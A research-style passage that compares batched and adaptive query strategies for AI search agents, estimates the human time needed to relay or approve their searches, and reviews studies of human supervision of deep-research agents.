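Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between searching once and searching adaptively. With their best retriever, a single query containing the whole question found 47.7% of the evidence documents in its first 100 results. GPT-5 retrieved a similar number of results, about 109, by making an average of 21.7 searches with five results each, and found 79.0% of the evidence documents, 31 percentage points more.

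Seeing earlier results explains only part of that difference. GPT-5 could also break the question into shorter queries about particular clues, and it could have written many of those before its first search. A batch of queries written in advance could therefore benefit from better wording, but not from seeing earlier results.

Wording alone can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues also tested BM25, an older retriever that matches keywords. With the whole question as the query, it found 4.7% of the evidence in 100 results. GPT-5 ran about 23 searches with the same retriever and found 61.7%. A paragraph of indirect clues is a very poor keyword query, and almost any sensible rewriting would work better. The gap between the single query and GPT-5's searches is 57 points with BM25 and 31 with the better retriever, so its size depends heavily on how well the retriever handles a long query.

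Some agents do barely better than one long query with a long list of results. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b found 49.3% of the evidence in about 119 results, and gpt-oss-120b found 52.6% in about 92. Both models could see every earlier result when they wrote a new query, but this helped them very little, since earlier results are only useful if the model can use them to write a better query.

The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because an agent's searches often return the same document more than once. Kimi K2.6, which found more distinct documents than any other agent in Liu and Zhu's study, got about 135 results from its 27 searches per question, but only 60.5 different documents. If GPT-5's results overlapped as much, its 109 results contained only about 49 different documents. The 100 results of a single query are all different, so GPT-5 probably found much more evidence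 than a single query does, from far fewer documents.

A searcher can also make up for having only one round by reading further down the list. The first 1,000 results of the whole-question query contained 76.7% of the evidence, almost as much as GPT-5 found. At 512 tokens each, those results would total about 512,000 tokens, compared with about 56,000 for GPT-5's results. This approach would also work much less well on the open web, because 1,000 results are 1% of a collection of about 100,000 documents but a far smaller share of the web.

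### Writing every query before seeing any result

The most direct test of planned against adaptive queries is in *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026). The paper is mainly about how best to spend a budget for testing search agents, and it uses this comparison as its test case.

Both versions of their agent sent four queries. In the Open version, the model wrote all four from the question and the list of queries so far, without seeing any results. In the Adaptive version, it saw the earlier results before writing each query after the first. The first query and its results were the same in both. A program then selected five documents from everything the four queries returned, and the same model used them to write an answer.

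The 446 questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets in which the answer depends on linking a few facts. An invented example would be "Where was the director of this film born?" Ning, Li and Kong scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for getting some of the words right. It is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of words in the agent's answer that belong to the correct one, and R is the share of words in the correct answer that the agent gave.

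Adaptive scored 1.66 points higher than Open on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval −0.27 to +3.65), so the true benefit could be anywhere from nothing to nearly four points. Adaptive also used 3.68 times as many tokens, because the model read the results before writing each new query. For questions of this kind, four queries written in advance seem to do almost as well.

The design may hide some of the benefit of adapting. One of the two methods for selecting the five documents adds 1/(60 + r) to a document's score for each query that returned it, where r is its position in the results. A document ranked tenth for two queries therefore scores 2/70 (about 0.029), more than the 1/61 (about 0.016) for a document ranked first for only one. If the model learns the director's name from its first search and uses it in the second, the best document from the second search may appear in only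 that list, and the program could pass over it in favour of documents that several vaguer queries returned. The other method avoids this problem by taking the top result from each query first. The 1.66 points are an average over both methods.

Both versions also scored low, at around 30, and the model ran with extended reasoning turned off. A stronger agent might make better use of feedback. More importantly, the model had only three chances to react to results, so we can learn little from this test about questions on which agents make dozens of searches.

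### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate how much seeing earlier results helps an agent answer deep questions. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as BrowseComp-Plus measure how well the whole agent performs and don't explicitly model the decisions that control its search.

BrowseComp-Plus would nevertheless be a good place to run one. An experimenter could give one agent exactly 24 queries per question, with five results each, and change only the number of rounds:

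| Rounds | Queries per round | What the agent has seen before its last query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | No results |
| 2 | 12 | Results of 12 queries |
| 4 | 6 | Results of 18 queries |
| 8 | 3 | Results of 21 queries |
| 24 | 1 | Results of 23 queries |

The model, the retriever and the total number of results would stay the same, so a difference in evidence recall would show what the extra rounds contributed. The agent should have as much time to reason before one large batch as it would have over 24 turns. Otherwise the single-round version could do worse simply because the model put less thought into its queries. The experimenter should also count distinct documents, since one version might return more repeats than another.

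Repeating the test on Chen and colleagues' enlarged collection would also help, because the distracting documents in the original may put a batch of searches at a disadvantage.

The tests on GPT-5 leave the same gap. GPT-5 answered 8% of the questions correctly without any tools and between 44% and 56% with a limit of 10 turns. Lin and colleagues report nothing in between, so accuracy after one, two or four rounds is unknown. In the example of finding a point on a line, the second round brought most of the saving. If the same is true of hard web questions, an agent could write one batch of searches, read the results, write a second batch and keep most of its accuracy. But if each round mainly supplies the one name that the next query needs, as in the article question, an agent limited to two batches would not get to most of the searches in the chain.

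## How much work would it be for a person to run the queries?

Relaying the searches for one BrowseComp question would take a person from half an hour to several hours, depending on the agent and on how much of each result the person passes back. For the questions people usually ask a chatbot, it would take a few minutes. Most of the time would be spent passing the text of the results back to the AI, which software can do instead.

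### A formula for the person's time

Some of the work in a stepwise relay comes once per round and some comes once per query. In each round, the person takes the AI's suggestions to a browser, brings back the results and waits for the next suggestion. For each query, they have to run the search and copy what it returns. If a run has R rounds and N queries, the person's time is

T = R × h + N × q

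where h is the time for one hand-over and q is the time for one query.

Suppose each query takes one minute. The rounds and queries in the table are averages from the agents' own runs. Liu and Zhu counted them on BrowseComp-Plus, and the live-web figures, which include pages the agents opened, come from *Search More, Think Less*.

| Run | Rounds | Queries | Hand-over minutes | Query minutes | Total minutes |
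|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of 20 queries | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| GLM 5.1, BrowseComp-Plus | 10.6 | 19.8 | 11 | 20 | about 30 |
| Kimi K2.6, BrowseComp-Plus | 27.1 | 27.4 | 27 | 27 | about 55 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, live web | 75.2 | 75.2 | 75 | 75 | about 150 |
| SMTL-100, live web | 60.4 | 211 | 60 | 211 | about 270 |
| MiroThinker v1.0, live web | 206 | 206 | 206 | 206 | about 410 |

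GLM 5.1 was more accurate than Kimi K2.6 and would take 25 fewer minutes of the person's time. A batch of 20 queries would save less than ten more minutes, and the AI couldn't react to any of the results, so batching isn't worth it on questions where reacting helps.

Sending several queries per round reduces the first term of the formula but not the second. If an agent sends b queries per round, then R = N / b, and

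T = N × (h / b + q)

The person still spends N × q running the queries, whatever the value of b. Grouping queries can therefore save at most h / (h + q) of the time needed to send them one at a time, which is half when h and q are both one minute. SMTL-100 took 71% fewer turns than MiroThinker v1.0 with about the same number of calls, but relaying its queries would take only about a third less time.

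The averages also combine successful and failed runs, and a person would spend longer on the failed ones. Across Liu and Zhu's six agents, wrong runs had 1.9 to 2.9 times as many searches as correct ones. If Kimi K2.6 falls in that range, its correct answers took about 17 to 21 searches each and its failures about 40 to 49. A person would then spend 35 to 40 minutes on a question that Kimi K2.6 got right and 80 to 100 minutes on one it got wrong. In the worst of the cases described earlier, the search for the author of a 2020 article, a person would copy and paste for three hours without finding the name.

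Ordinary questions would take a person much less work. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that when everyday prompts led chatbots to search, the median number of web queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Claude sent its queries one at a time, so relaying two would take four minutes. Grok sent several together, and relaying four in a single round would take five minutes. The queries were also far shorter than the prompts, so they would be quick to copy.

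### How long a search takes a person

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gives the most useful measurements of how long people take. The researchers wrote questions about 800 PDF documents, such as government reports and financial filings, and gave people and AI agents the same keyword search engine. They logged every query and page view. People took a median of two minutes and an average of 3.3 minutes per question, from reading it to giving an answer.

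The annotators got about half of the questions right with their first query, so a typical search, including the thinking and reading, probably took a minute or two. Someone who only runs a query and copies the results page has less to do, so one minute is a reasonable guess for q. That may be too low for someone who has to switch between a chat window and a browser, because the annotators were professionals using an interface built for the task.

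None of the studies in this section timed the hand-over, part of which is waiting for the model. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 took about 25 minutes per question when it made one call per turn. It probably took 40 or 50 turns, so each turn lasted roughly half a minute with no person involved. Even someone who copies and pastes very quickly will find it hard to get a turn much below that.

In the same study, a relay wouldn't have been worth setting up. People and the best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, both answered 82.2% of the questions correctly, so a relay wouldn't have improved accuracy on average. Relaying four queries at two minutes each would also have taken a person longer than finding the answer unaided. But most of these questions needed only one page of evidence, and the searchers knew that the answer was somewhere in the collection. A relay makes more sense for questions like those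 Tang and colleagues collected, which people with a search engine couldn't answer in ten minutes.

### What the person has to bring back

The estimate of one minute per query assumes that the person copies the search engine's results page, which usually shows a title and a line or two from each site. The agents on BrowseComp-Plus got more text for each search: the openings of five documents, about 2,500 tokens in total. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of the questions, the opening of at least one gold document still contained the answer. They didn't test excerpts as short as those on an ordinary results page.

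To give the AI the same input as one search call, a person would have to run the search, open five pages and copy the first few paragraphs of each.

Copying whole pages takes less care, but the text soon exceeds what a model can read. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average 5,179 words, or about 6,900 tokens, so copying five per search adds roughly 35,000 tokens each time. A model that can read 128,000 tokens would run out of room on the fourth search.

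Summarising properly takes even longer. The openings of the five documents come to about 1,900 words, which take about eight minutes to read at an assumed 240 words per minute, before the person starts writing. The next table shows the total time for each way of returning the results. The minutes per query are assumptions, and hand-overs take one minute except in the first row, where software does them.

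| What the person does for each query | Minutes per query | GLM 5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Batch of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves it, and software returns the text | 1/6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Copies the results page | 1 | 30 | 55 | 21 |
| Opens five results and copies the start of each | 3 | 70 | 109 | 61 |
| Reads the five openings and summarises them | 8 | 169 | 246 | 161 |

In the last two rows, the time per query accounts for nearly all of the total. The number of rounds greatly affects what the AI can find out but has little effect on the person's workload. At three minutes per query, relaying GLM 5.1's queries takes only nine minutes longer than running a batch of 20.

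A two-sentence summary is quicker, but it replaces most of what the AI would have read. Search results made up 66% to 85% of the text that Liu and Zhu's agents accumulated, and the pages the agents opened made up 2% to 16%. The rest was mostly the models' own reasoning.

The wording of the results also influences what the agent searches for next. Ning and colleagues checked whether each new word that agents added to their queries had appeared in anything the agents had already retrieved. On average, 54% had. Some came from results more than one step back, so a person can't safely drop the older results either.

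The 54% doesn't measure how many words the agents took from the results, because a model may have been about to use a word anyway, and common words will match by chance. Still, agents evidently pick up many of their search terms as they go, and a summary is most likely to leave out the details that supply them, such as a co-author, a former company name or the local word for something. The person summarising has no reason to think such a detail matters until they see the next query.

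None of this is a problem if software returns the text, because the model receives the same results as an autonomous agent and the person only has to read and approve each short query. At ten seconds each, approving Kimi K2.6's 27 queries would take under five minutes. The person would still have to be available throughout the run, which may be the larger burden. Other systems require even less of the person. In *InterDeepResearch* (2026), for instance, the agent searches by itself and the user can interrupt and redirect it.

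A person can also save time by skipping repeated queries. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) finds that agents often go back to a query they have already sent, probably when they are stuck in a loop. A program will run the query again, but a person can take a few seconds to tell the AI that it already has those results and ask for something different, which may get it out of the loop.

### How people search by themselves

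People choosing their own queries may send far fewer than an agent would. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), participants looking for research data using ChatGPT or Perplexity sent about four queries per task, nearly all in ordinary sentences. A person running Kimi K2.6's searches for it would need to send about seven times as many.

Agents may need more searches partly because they start badly. On the PDF questions, people were right about 50% of the time after one query. Gemini 3 Pro was right about 12% of the time after one step and caught up by the ninth step.

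The first-step comparison may exaggerate the gap. Models could answer between 9% and 15% of these questions without any documents, by guessing or from memory. In the published procedure, giving the answer counts as a step. If the researchers counted steps that way in this comparison, a Gemini run limited to one step did no searching, and its 12% score came from guessing or memory.

The evidence about what searchers do after a failed query is stronger. People quickly tried something else, whereas many agents reworded the query slightly and carried on. To measure the effect, the researchers ordered each searcher's questions by effort and tracked how far the running count of correct answers drifted from what the searcher's average accuracy would predict. The drift had a range of 14.6 for people and between 22.9 and 73.2 for the agents. A large range usually means that a searcher puts the most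 effort into questions it gets wrong.

On a test of 500 questions, people correctly answered 54 that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, and Gemini correctly answered 53 that people got wrong. At least one of them was right on about nine questions in ten, compared with about eight in ten for either alone. People mostly failed by misreading a page they had found, while Gemini was as likely to miss the right document as to misread it. A person who relays the AI's queries and occasionally adds one of their own could therefore find documents that the AI would have missed.

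Tang and colleagues describe a related difference in scientific searching. Experts usually narrow a search with structured filters and named entities, while agents guess an answer and then check it. For example, an expert looking for a protein might set the species and size range in a database's search form, whereas an agent would search for the name of a protein it already had in mind. Tang and colleagues give one example of the agents' approach and don't measure how often either group searches this way.

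If this is right, an expert who relays an agent's queries will run searches they wouldn't have chosen. They may also notice that the database has a filter for what the agent is trying to guess. Filling in a search form takes longer than pasting a query, but one filtered search could replace a dozen guessed queries.

### Queries that an AI drafts and a person runs

Medical researchers have already studied one version of this arrangement. A systematic review tries to find every study on a narrow question. It relies on a long Boolean query, which joins alternative terms with OR and separate concepts with AND. Specialist librarians can spend weeks writing one. Researchers have been testing whether language models can draft these queries, and some now split the job into stages. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), for example, has GPT-4o-mini pick out the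 patients, treatments and outcomes in the question, then find keywords for each concept and combine them.

By the cost formula, this takes one round and one query, or about two minutes. Writing the query by hand takes much longer. In *Assessing the Efficacy of ChatGPT Versus Human Researchers in Identifying Relevant Studies*, an older comparison on a single topic, ChatGPT took about ten minutes to get from the topic to a set of studies ready for screening. People took an hour, but their searches were more precise.

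The best evidence on query quality comes from *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025). Wang, Scells and colleagues had ten models write queries for published reviews, ran them on the medical database PubMed, and compared the results with the studies the reviewers had judged relevant. On the larger of their two sets of reviews, the original hand-written queries found 84% of the relevant studies on average. The best result from a model was 65%, by OpenAI's o1.

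The model's query was much more precise. About 11% of the records it returned were relevant, compared with 2% for the hand-written queries. At those rates, for a review with 100 relevant studies, the hand-written query would find 84 of them among about 4,000 records, and o1's would find 65 among about 600. These figures are rough because averages over many reviews don't combine exactly. They show that most of the work is reading the returned records, which the formula leaves out.

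Reviewers accept that work because they need to avoid missing studies. In *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, the original searches of published reviews had a median precision of 0.83%, so someone had to look through about 120 records for each relevant one. For a BrowseComp question, where one document may be enough to find the answer, o1's shorter list would often be better.

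Models can match the experts' recall, but only by returning far more records. For the smaller set of reviews, Wang and colleagues gave the models studies already known to be relevant, had them write a query from each, and joined the queries with OR. One version of GPT-3.5 reached 74% recall this way, compared with 72% for the hand-written queries. Only about one in 5,000 of the records it returned was relevant, compared with one in 29 for the hand-written queries.

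Recall varied widely between models. With the same prompt, it ranged on the larger set from 11% for a small Mistral model to 65% for o1. Some of the failures were elementary. For a review about rabies vaccines, GPT-4 and several other models required every document to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis". Those terms describe the review the researchers are writing, not the studies they need for it, so the condition can exclude every relevant result. A librarian could delete it in seconds before running the query.

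Other faults are harder to see. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote significantly better search strategies than GPT-3.5, judged by guidelines that librarians use to review each other's work. GPT-4 was particularly good at including suitable subject headings. But when Wang and colleagues ran queries written by both models, GPT-4's had lower recall than those of a GPT-3.5 model with every prompt that didn't supply example studies. The two studies used different topics and prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a query can look good to an expert and still find few of the relevant studies. This is a problem if a person only approves queries by reading them.

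AI-drafted queries are also hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues first tested ChatGPT on this task in 2023. *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024) repeated the work with newer models, and Wang and colleagues then ran the tests again. When the prompt included one example of a good query, recall was 50% in the original study, 14% in the 2024 study and 51% in the third. The last two figures are for the same version of GPT-3.5.

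Most of the difference came from whether the researchers checked that the queries worked. Many queries in the 2024 study were invalid and returned nothing. Wang and colleagues had the model try again, up to 20 times, until its query returned between one and a million records. A person running the searches would naturally do the same, but each failed attempt would add another round.

Once a Boolean query is final, however, anyone can rerun it on the same database and dates and get the same records. Reviewers publish their queries partly for that reason. A batch of web queries offers some of the same advantage because the person has a written list of every search, although web results change.

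People are inconsistent too, even with the same software. In *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, librarians built searches with a tool that counts the words in relevant papers and doesn't use a language model. For one review, one librarian's search found 84% of the relevant studies, another's found 39%, and the conventional search found 58%. If a person runs an agent's queries, some of the variation in the results will come from that person.

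### Would people run the queries they are given?

The formula assumes that the person runs every query the AI suggests, but running 27 small queries to find a single fact would try most people's patience. These studies don't show how often people would run them all, or how many rounds they would tolerate before settling for the answer they had. The systematic reviews are little help here, because a librarian runs one important query as part of a paid job.

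No trial has turned up that directly compares people running AI-suggested queries with an AI agent browsing on its own. The closest is *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026), in which people worked on search tasks with a partner, using either Google Search or one of three AI agents. It compares searching by hand with asking an agent, but has no condition in which the AI writes the queries and people run them.

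It does show that people will go through many exchanges with an AI on one task. With an agent that answered without external sources, participants made 25.6 requests per task, nearly as many exchanges as a relay with Kimi K2.6 would need. With an agent that searched for them, they made 11.5, about as many as a relay with GLM 5.1 would need. But they asked their own questions and read the answers, which is more interesting than copying text between windows, and they had someone to share the work with.

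Partners exchanged messages for longer with the agents than with Google Search. They also shared fewer links, with 2.1 per task for participants using the searching agent and 11.8 for those using Google. Participants with the searching agent may have read more pages than they shared, but they had less need to look at any. Someone who runs the queries by hand has to see at least the results page every time, so they have more chances to notice when the AI has gone wrong.

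## Which divisions of work between person and agent keep the benefit of deep search?

A division of work keeps the benefit of deep search if the agent can still choose each query after reading earlier results. A person can watch, interrupt or approve the search without losing that benefit, as long as software runs the queries and returns the full results. The few experiments so far suggest that people help most by correcting the agent's direction at a handful of points, but only one small study measured this on questions that needed deep search.

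The table compares the arrangements for a run in which the agent would send 27 queries one at a time, about the average for Kimi K2.6. At most 26 of them can be based on earlier results, since there are none before the first query.

| Arrangement | Rounds that need the person | Queries that can react to results | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous browsing | 0 | 26 | The question |
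| Strategy written by the user | 0 once the run starts | Those the strategy provides for | The procedure |
| Supervision with interruption | As many as the person chooses | 26 | The direction |
| Suggestions that run unless the person objects | Only those with an objection | 26 | Any query they catch in time |
| Approval of every query | 27 | 26 | Every query |
| Stepwise relay | 27 | 26 | Every query and the text the AI reads |
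| Query batch | 1 | 0 | The whole list, before any results |
| Autonomous search of a stored collection | 0 | 26 | What the AI can find |

By the earlier formula, a round takes a minute or more if the person copies text by hand, but only seconds if they approve a query and software does the rest.

### A search strategy written by the user

*Universal Deep Research* (Belcak and Molchanov, 2025) describes an NVIDIA prototype that lets users decide how the search proceeds. The user writes a question and, separately, a list of steps in ordinary language. A language model turns the steps into a program, which runs the searches and calls on the model only for the jobs that the steps give it, such as summarising or ranking.

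In early versions of Belcak and Molchanov's system, the model often skipped steps or added conditions that the user hadn't asked for. They almost eliminated this by making the model label each piece of code with the step it carried out. The program stores its findings outside the model's context window, so a model that reads only 8,000 tokens at a time can complete a long run.

Later queries can use earlier results, but only in ways the user has foreseen. For the question about the article's author, a user could write, "Find the creators of the audio work, then find whom they interviewed, then search for articles by those people." To write that, the user must already see how the clues connect. If the search takes an unexpected turn, the user can stop it and ask for a report on its findings so far, but can't redirect it.

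Belcak and Molchanov demonstrate the system with example strategies but don't compare its accuracy with that of other agents, so we don't know how well it would handle questions that need deep search. Users found it tedious to write a strategy good enough for varied questions, even when they liked the control. Belcak and Molchanov recommend giving users a library of strategies to adapt.

### Interrupting an agent that searches by itself

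*InterDeepResearch* displays the agent's searches as a graph while they happen, and the user can stop the run at any point to give a new instruction. In the paper's example, a headhunter wants to find Chinese founders in one intake of Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups. She sees the agent searching haphazardly and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later she notices a series of failed page requests, checks the list and discovers that the agent has made up company names. Both times she corrects the agent's approach without writing a query herself.

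In the developers' study, 15 frequent users of deep-research tools each chose a task, such as listing video games built around AI, and then explored a question of their own. Tasks like the games list take many searches, but few of those depend on one another. On a five-point scale, participants rated the ability to steer the agent 4.40 and their satisfaction with the results 4.47. These ratings show that people liked steering, but the study doesn't show whether it improved the answers, because there was no comparison group with an unsteered agent and the developers ran their accuracy tests without user involvement.

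In *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on 22 questions from BrowseComp-ZH, which need deep search. Their agent, Deep Cognition, shows its reasoning and queries, and the user can pause it to give feedback or add information.

| Who supervised the agent | Correct answers out of 22 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 40.9% |
| Four people with middle-school-level knowledge | 10 | 45.5% |
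| Four people with graduate-level knowledge | 16 | 72.7% |

OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products each answered 9 as well. The knowledgeable supervisors therefore added seven correct answers, while the others added one. This suggests that being able to interrupt an agent helps little unless the person knows enough to see what has gone wrong.

With 22 questions and four people per group, one unusually good searcher could account for much of the difference. The graduates may also have known or worked out some answers themselves. Ye and colleagues had no group of graduates who searched without the agent. The result is the best available evidence that supervision improves deep search, but it needs repeating on a larger scale.

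Ye and colleagues also asked 13 graduate students to spend up to 30 minutes with Deep Cognition on a problem of their own and rate the reports. Across six measures of quality, the reports averaged 2.52 out of 5 without steering and 4.10 with it. But reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the students didn't steer in this way, averaged 4.30. Steering brought the weaker system close to the stronger one, so choosing a better agent might have achieved as much with less effort.

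The students chose to clarify the question, supply sources they knew and redirect the browsing, but left reasoning and summarising to the agent. Ye and colleagues conclude that people like to delegate mechanical work and take part in the decisions that need more thought. A stepwise relay does the opposite, because the person copies and pastes while the AI decides where to look.

### Suggestions that run unless the user objects

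*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that suggests one action at a time, such as clicking a link or typing in a box. It highlights the action on the page, explains the reason for it and goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds. The user can also take over for several steps and then hand back control, and the model receives those steps as input.

The test used 27 tasks from WebArena, which simulates shops, forums and other websites. Three of the paper's authors acted as the users.

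| Who acted | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, people did only 15.2% of the steps and intervened less than once per task. The six-point advantage over a person alone was a difference of fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and the users had helped build the tool. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the agent saved people work than that it made them more accurate. With the much weaker Llama model, people did nearly half the steps and succeeded less often than they did alone.

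These tasks didn't need deep search. They took seven or eight steps with GPT-4o, mostly clicks and typing within one site. Users could often see at once that something was wrong, and they typically intervened when the agent repeated an invalid action or opened an obviously unsuitable tab. A misguided search query is harder to recognise. When GLM 5.1 looked for the state bird in India, each query would have seemed reasonable to someone who hadn't questioned the model's reading of the border clue.

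A five-second pause before each query would add at most two and a quarter minutes to a run of 27 queries. But a user who looks away during the pause has in effect approved the query. If the purpose is to let the user stop particular queries, the software should wait for an answer.

### How often should a person step in?

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a system that takes a research idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. The system has 23 stages, and the level determines where it pauses for human input. They tested every level on the same ten machine-learning topics and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting 5 or more as acceptance.

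| Mode | Where it pauses | Pauses | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
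| CoPilot | All six points in the two rows above | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | The end of every phase | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The published acceptance rates, such as 87.5% for CoPilot, leave out topics that produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, CoPilot produced seven acceptable papers and Step-by-Step produced five. The paper's text gives 19 interventions for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, while its table gives 6 and 23, perhaps because some pauses involved several exchanges.

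Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than either full automation or approval of every step. They think approvals at unimportant stages add noise. But an approval that changes nothing shouldn't make a paper worse, so part of CoPilot's lead over Step-by-Step may be luck. Scores can vary a lot between runs. When the researchers ran the fully automatic system three times per topic and kept the best paper, its mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62, higher than Step-by-Step's score in single runs.

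A larger comparison shows a smaller benefit. It covered 25 topics and scored the code, its execution and the analysis of results. CoPilot got 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto got 0.596, with most of the difference coming from the analysis.

The tasks involved some literature searching, but success depended mainly on designing and running good experiments. In one automatic run, all eight methods that the paper was supposed to compare produced identical results, and the system wrote the paper anyway. In the CoPilot run, the human guidance included checking whether the methods produced different results. The equivalent check in a web search would be whether a candidate answer fits every clue, which takes a few interventions however many queries the agent sends.

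The system can also pause to ask for help when it estimates that it is uncertain. None of the seven modes isolates this feature, and it depends on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with their accuracy and found an average error of about 9 percentage points for GPT-5 but 55 for GPT-4.1. A person who waited for GPT-4.1 to report low confidence would miss many of its mistakes.

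### Better retrieval can replace some of the searching

A better search engine reduces the need for depth because the agent gets useful documents from queries that would otherwise fail. Chen and colleagues ran the same agents with BM25, the keyword retriever, and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, their strongest retriever. Qwen3 converts queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

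| Agent | Searches with BM25 | Accuracy with BM25 | Searches with the stronger retriever | Accuracy with the stronger retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.2 | 55.9% | 21.7 | 70.1% |
| o3 | 25.9 | 49.3% | 24.0 | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.2 | 15.5% | 10.2 | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4 | 14.6% | 8.7 | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 19.5 | 28.7% | 18.4 | 42.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 9.7 | 23.7% | 9.6 | 37.6% |
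| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 2.1 | 9.5% | 2.2 | 24.9% |

Agents made only slightly fewer searches with the stronger retriever (1.5 fewer on average for GPT-5), so it would hardly shorten a relay by itself. But accuracy rose so much that the number of searches per correct answer fell from about 42 to 31 for GPT-5, and from 71 to 24 for GPT-4.1.

The gpt-oss results show more directly that good retrieval can replace deep search. At low effort, the model answered 24.9% of the questions correctly with about two searches and the stronger retriever. It needed medium effort and nearly ten searches to reach 23.7% with BM25. It also did better with ten searches and the stronger retriever than with nineteen searches and BM25, even though it reasoned less when using the stronger retriever.

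BM25 is a weak starting point, so people who already use a good search engine can't expect an improvement this large. Chen and colleagues didn't measure where commercial search engines fall between the two retrievers.

GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when given all the marked evidence, which shows what perfect retrieval could achieve. Annotators confirmed that the documents contained the answers to the remaining 6.5%, so those errors came from the model's reasoning. When it searched with the stronger retriever, GPT-4.1 scored 35.4%. Given the right documents, even a model that isn't built for extended reasoning can answer nearly all of these questions without further searches.

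Someone who already has the relevant documents, such as a lawyer with a case file, can give them to the agent and skip the search. The evidence for a BrowseComp-Plus question averages about 42,000 tokens, which many models can read at once, though the evidence for 50 questions was too long for Qwen3-32B. For most hard questions, however, finding the relevant documents is the main difficulty.

### Searching a stored collection

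An agent can also run all its own searches on a collection of documents that someone saved in advance. It can react to every result without a person relaying anything. If the retriever runs on the same computer or private network as the agent, the queries don't go to an outside company, and the agent needs no connection to the live web.

Having an agent search a stored collection comes close to the fixed set of safe data-gathering actions that Karnofsky was willing to allow a tool. All BrowseComp-Plus results, including GPT-5's 70.1%, come from agents that worked this way, so a stored collection doesn't prevent deep search. Companies also use this approach for their own records. Belcak and Molchanov describe an NVIDIA assistant for such collections that plans a report, searches, writes a draft, looks for gaps and runs further queries to fill them.

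Storage is not much of an obstacle, since an ordinary laptop could hold the documents in either version of BrowseComp-Plus. The original has roughly 3.2 gigabytes of text, and the enlarged version adds ten billion tokens, or about 40 gigabytes at four characters per token. The retriever's index needs additional space.

The main limitation is that the collection has to contain the answer. Chen and colleagues made sure of this for BrowseComp-Plus, but someone who saves documents before knowing the question can't. A collection also goes out of date. Saved collections suit research on settled material, such as a company's archive or a body of case law, much better than questions about current events or obscure people.

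Adding documents to a collection makes it more likely to contain an answer, but can make the answer harder to find. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection, the share of the evidence that the stronger retriever found in its first 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6%, using the whole question as the query. BM25's share rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, probably because a larger collection gives it better estimates of which words are rare. These figures may overstate the stronger retriever's decline, since some of the added documents may be useful but not marked as evidence.

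### What human control can protect against

Live searching discloses every query to the search engine and sends a request to each site the agent opens. A company researching a possible takeover could reveal its plans through a series of queries, even if none of them mentions a takeover. Ning and colleagues could study agents' requests because the search service had kept them.

A person who reviews each query can remove a client's name before the agent sends it. Running the queries by hand adds little further protection, and it may disclose more if the person is logged in to the search engine under their own name.

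Agents' queries reveal some information about the user, but less than their final reports do. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant fact about the user. They scored how far this difference showed in the outputs, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (both outputs consistently followed their own version of the fact). Across 110 pairs, search and page requests scored 0.15 and final recommendations 0.83. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and the request score measures which version of the fact a request fits, not whether it contains private details.

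The same result shows a weakness of having a person approve queries. In an earlier set of runs, the agents looked into the same broad subproblem for both versions of the user in 363 of 390 comparisons. In the main study, some pairs showed no difference in their requests. Among those pairs whose final recommendations the evaluators could read, 27 of 28 still differed in the expected direction. A person who checked only the queries would therefore learn little about how the agent was using what it knew about them, and would also need to read the report.

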